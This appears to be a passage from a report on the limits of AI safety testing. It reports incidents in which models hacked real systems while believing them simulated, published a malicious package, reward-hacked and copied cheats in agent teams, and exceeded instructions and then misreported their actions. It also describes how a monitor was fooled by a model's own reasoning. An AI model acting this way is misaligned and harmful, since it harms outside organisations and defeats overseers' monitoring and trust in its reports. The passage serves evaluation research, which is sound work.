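The open connection explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it kept attacking them. In July, Anthropic leaned towards blaming an operational failure, because Claude had described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. Anthropic says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about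 its own beliefs.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before, but its audits before release had not shown that they could be this severe. None of its tests had included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its routine tests.

Anthropic had one faint warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the gap was no larger than past variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. As with the flattering update, evidence that people preferred the product outweighed a weak sign of trouble. The company now calls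 removing the tasks a mistake.

Anthropic also ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript after the event. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions with access to the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent without it. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A judge can therefore fail by accepting the target's own account of its actions.

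Chance also made one model look much more cautious than it was. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its internal research model, the most recent of those involved, had stopped by itself in a single run. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed away only about 5.5 percent of the time.

### Measuring whether a model thinks it is being tested

These incidents also show how hard it is to measure evaluation awareness. Researchers can read a model's reasoning, question the model, change the evidence it sees and observe how it responds, or examine its internal activity. Anthropic tried all of these on the Mythos 5 run, and the results conflicted.

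Anthropic analysed Mythos 5's reasoning and found that the model clearly recognised new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 percent of cases. When Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the run, the copies judged 79 percent of it likely to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs but seldom did so during its task.

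Mythos 5's answers to direct questions depended on when and how researchers asked. Soon after it settled on its plan, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world, but almost none did by the time it published the malicious package. The share of answers acknowledging this also rose from 13 to 27 percent when the question included a promise to keep the answer private. The model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

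What a model writes about its situation can have little to do with what it does. When Anthropic added signs at one point in the run that the target was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. It still took actions outside its test environment in about 45 percent of replays, much as before. The model gave up its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of replays.

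A developer therefore can't infer from a high rate of evaluation awareness how much that awareness affects the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change the model's apparent surroundings while keeping the task the same, then measure its actions. They also need cues strong enough to change the model's judgement about whether it is being tested. With weaker cues, a finding of no effect may only mean that this judgement didn't change.

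### When a model behaves worse in a test

People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Kane and colleagues' planted models were built to do this, misbehaving only when they seemed to be unobserved. Mythos 5 made more admissions when it expected privacy, which fits the same pattern, though the increase was not large. Anthropic warns that more capable models may learn to behave well selectively during evaluations.

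In the hacking exercises, however, models behaved worse when they believed their surroundings were fake. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. Sometimes Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it was dealing with were bots or actors.

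A failure rate measured in testing is harder to interpret if the model does serious harm only when it concludes that its surroundings are fake. The rate is then the share of runs in which the model reaches that conclusion, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it does serious harm. A rate of 33 percent could mean that the model always concludes its surroundings are fake and does harm a third of the time, or that it reaches that conclusion a third of the time and then always does harm. Suppose that in real use the model wrongly reaches that conclusion in one comparable task out of a hundred. It would then do serious harm in about 0.33 percent of tasks in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

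Either figure would be far below 33 percent, so this test may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. Anthropic adds that its automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that a model in a simulated exercise is right to think it is in a simulation. But models can also mistake real systems for fake ones, as the July disclosures show. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this mistake because so much of their training is in simulations. The newer models concluded less often that the exercise was fake, and when they did, they caused harm less often.

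Anthropic also tested a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38 percent of runs. This variant is a positive control of the kind Kaur recommends. Without it, the eight clean results might have meant only that the scenario could not provoke an attack from any model. The control doesn't show that the scenario would catch a model that is more suspicious of tests.

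### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

All of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of Claude working alone. Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that an agent that behaves well alone may not do so among other agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

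Each agent in the study received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs. An automatic check labelled each program as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. Of the agents who saw an accepted program that cheated, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest programs.

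A red team that tested this model alone would see some cheating but would have no reason to expect nearly every agent in a team to cheat. As in the gift card example, the test lacks the trigger. Suppose the furniture shop's assistants can consult a log of earlier refunds, and the log lists one wrongful refund as approved. Tests that start with an empty log would not show whether the other assistants copy it.

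Testers don't need a large team of agents to supply this trigger. In many of the 17 experiments, Vaid gave one agent at a time a planted record containing a cheat. When lone agents instead read a single sentence saying that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do so, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

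AI agents can copy a cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Where a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from an honest agent worked well before the system had accepted the cheat, but much less well afterwards. A developer who measures only how accurately a reviewer spots cheating would miss the effect of rejected work on agents who read it.

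The results varied between models and settings. An accepted cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference may depend on the version and the task. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, reaching 30 percent after three rounds in networks without warnings. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

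These experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so it is unknown how often a first cheat appears in real teams. But the experiments changed one feature at a time, which makes them better evidence of a cause than the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, where many things differed at once. In both the experiments and Anthropic's incidents, some models broke the rules when they had no permitted way to succeed. Testers could include more impossible tasks without knowing which rule a model will break.

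### Looking for failures in real conversations

Testers can avoid guessing some triggers by replaying messages people have already sent. The furniture shop could give last month's customer messages to a new version of its assistant. Some of those customers paid with gift cards, so the replay would include the situation the testers had not thought of. The shop would still need a judge that counts store credit. OpenAI's A/B test missed the flattery even though it used real people in live conversations.

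A replay also becomes less realistic once the new version gives a different answer, because the customer's next message was a response to the old version and may make no sense after the new one. Testers can either limit each replay to a single reply or have another model play the customer, which brings back some of the guesswork about what a customer would say.

Anthropic's replays of the hacking incidents show how misleading replayed transcripts can be. When Claude Opus 5 took over the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it always declined to continue. On the internal research model's transcript, it almost always continued. In the simulated exercise, where it acted from the beginning, it did serious harm in 31 percent of runs. The tests also differ in other ways, so the gaps between their results don't measure the error introduced by replaying a transcript.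 But a developer who had replayed only the Mythos 5 incident would have been far too confident in Opus 5.

Another approach is to search stored records for past failures, but a search can miss some. Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent to look through roughly 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that is investigating the incidents. One transcript in the set contained the fourth incident.

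Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40 percent. The researchers also knew what those incidents looked like, so the rate for unfamiliar failures could be even lower.

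Anthropic was searching records of its own tests and training, but published only one transcript, lightly redacted, to protect the organisations involved. Customers' conversations are more sensitive. The shop's records contain addresses, complaints and perhaps personal details such as a divorce. The shop could remove these details before replaying a conversation, but it might also remove the trigger. For example, if its software deleted every payment detail, nobody could tell which customers had used gift cards.

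Keeping records of conversations can deter people, as Anthropic's 30-day rule did with some outside testers of Claude Fable 5. Customers with something confidential to discuss may stay away for the same reason, and their conversations would then be missing from the records. The records also can't include situations that haven't arisen yet, and forecasts of rare failures based on past queries have the same limit.

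### A model that OpenAI held back

Testing also stops some models before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), tests had found that it could exceed a user's instructions and misreport its actions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns.

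A judge that relies on the model's own report would miss both failures, since a model that oversteps its instructions and then misdescribes its actions can look obedient. OpenAI's tests evidently found the discrepancy, perhaps by comparing the model's reports with what it had done. News coverage doesn't include how often this happened or how the tests worked, so outsiders can't judge whether the same method would have caught a rarer or subtler case.

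The decision also differs from the one OpenAI made about GPT-4o. In 2025, the company said it used evaluations of deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch, and promised to change this after the sycophancy case. Seventeen months later, it gave up a planned release over a problem of this kind. The promise may not have caused the decision, since a model built to do more complex work without help can do more damage by exceeding its instructions. But the decision shows that OpenAI can stop a commercially important product because of its alignment tests.

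### Why public cases cannot give a miss rate

Cases like these are not enough to calculate how often testing fails. The miss rate would be the number of serious failures that testing missed divided by the total number that existed, including those it caught, and neither number is public.

The share of failures that testing misses can't be calculated from public cases alone, because developers may fix some failures privately and others may remain unnoticed. Suppose the public knows of five failures that testing missed and one that it caught. The apparent miss rate is five out of six, or 83 percent. If testing also caught 44 failures that developers repaired without telling anyone, the rate falls to five out of 50, or 10 percent. If, on top of that, another 50 failures escaped testing and nobody has noticed them yet, the rate rises to 55 out of 100, or 55 percent.

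Developers have little reason to announce routine repairs, since a fault that testers catch early may never affect anyone outside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because OpenAI cancelled a whole release. Failures that reach the public are easier to see, but companies don't always disclose them quickly. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, TechSpot accuses Google of keeping its incidents quiet for months. Irregular says that it notified the affected laboratories in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on the day the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story.

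Unknown failures are harder to allow for. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed the earliest one. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious enough that users noticed it within days, but a fault that gave a few people slightly worse medical advice might never produce a case that anyone would recognise as a failure.

Even with complete records, people would have to agree on what counts as one missed failure. The misconfiguration in Irregular's tests could count as one, because a single fix would have prevented all the resulting break-ins. It could also count as three, one for each developer that confirmed such an incident, or as one for each organisation whose systems a model entered.
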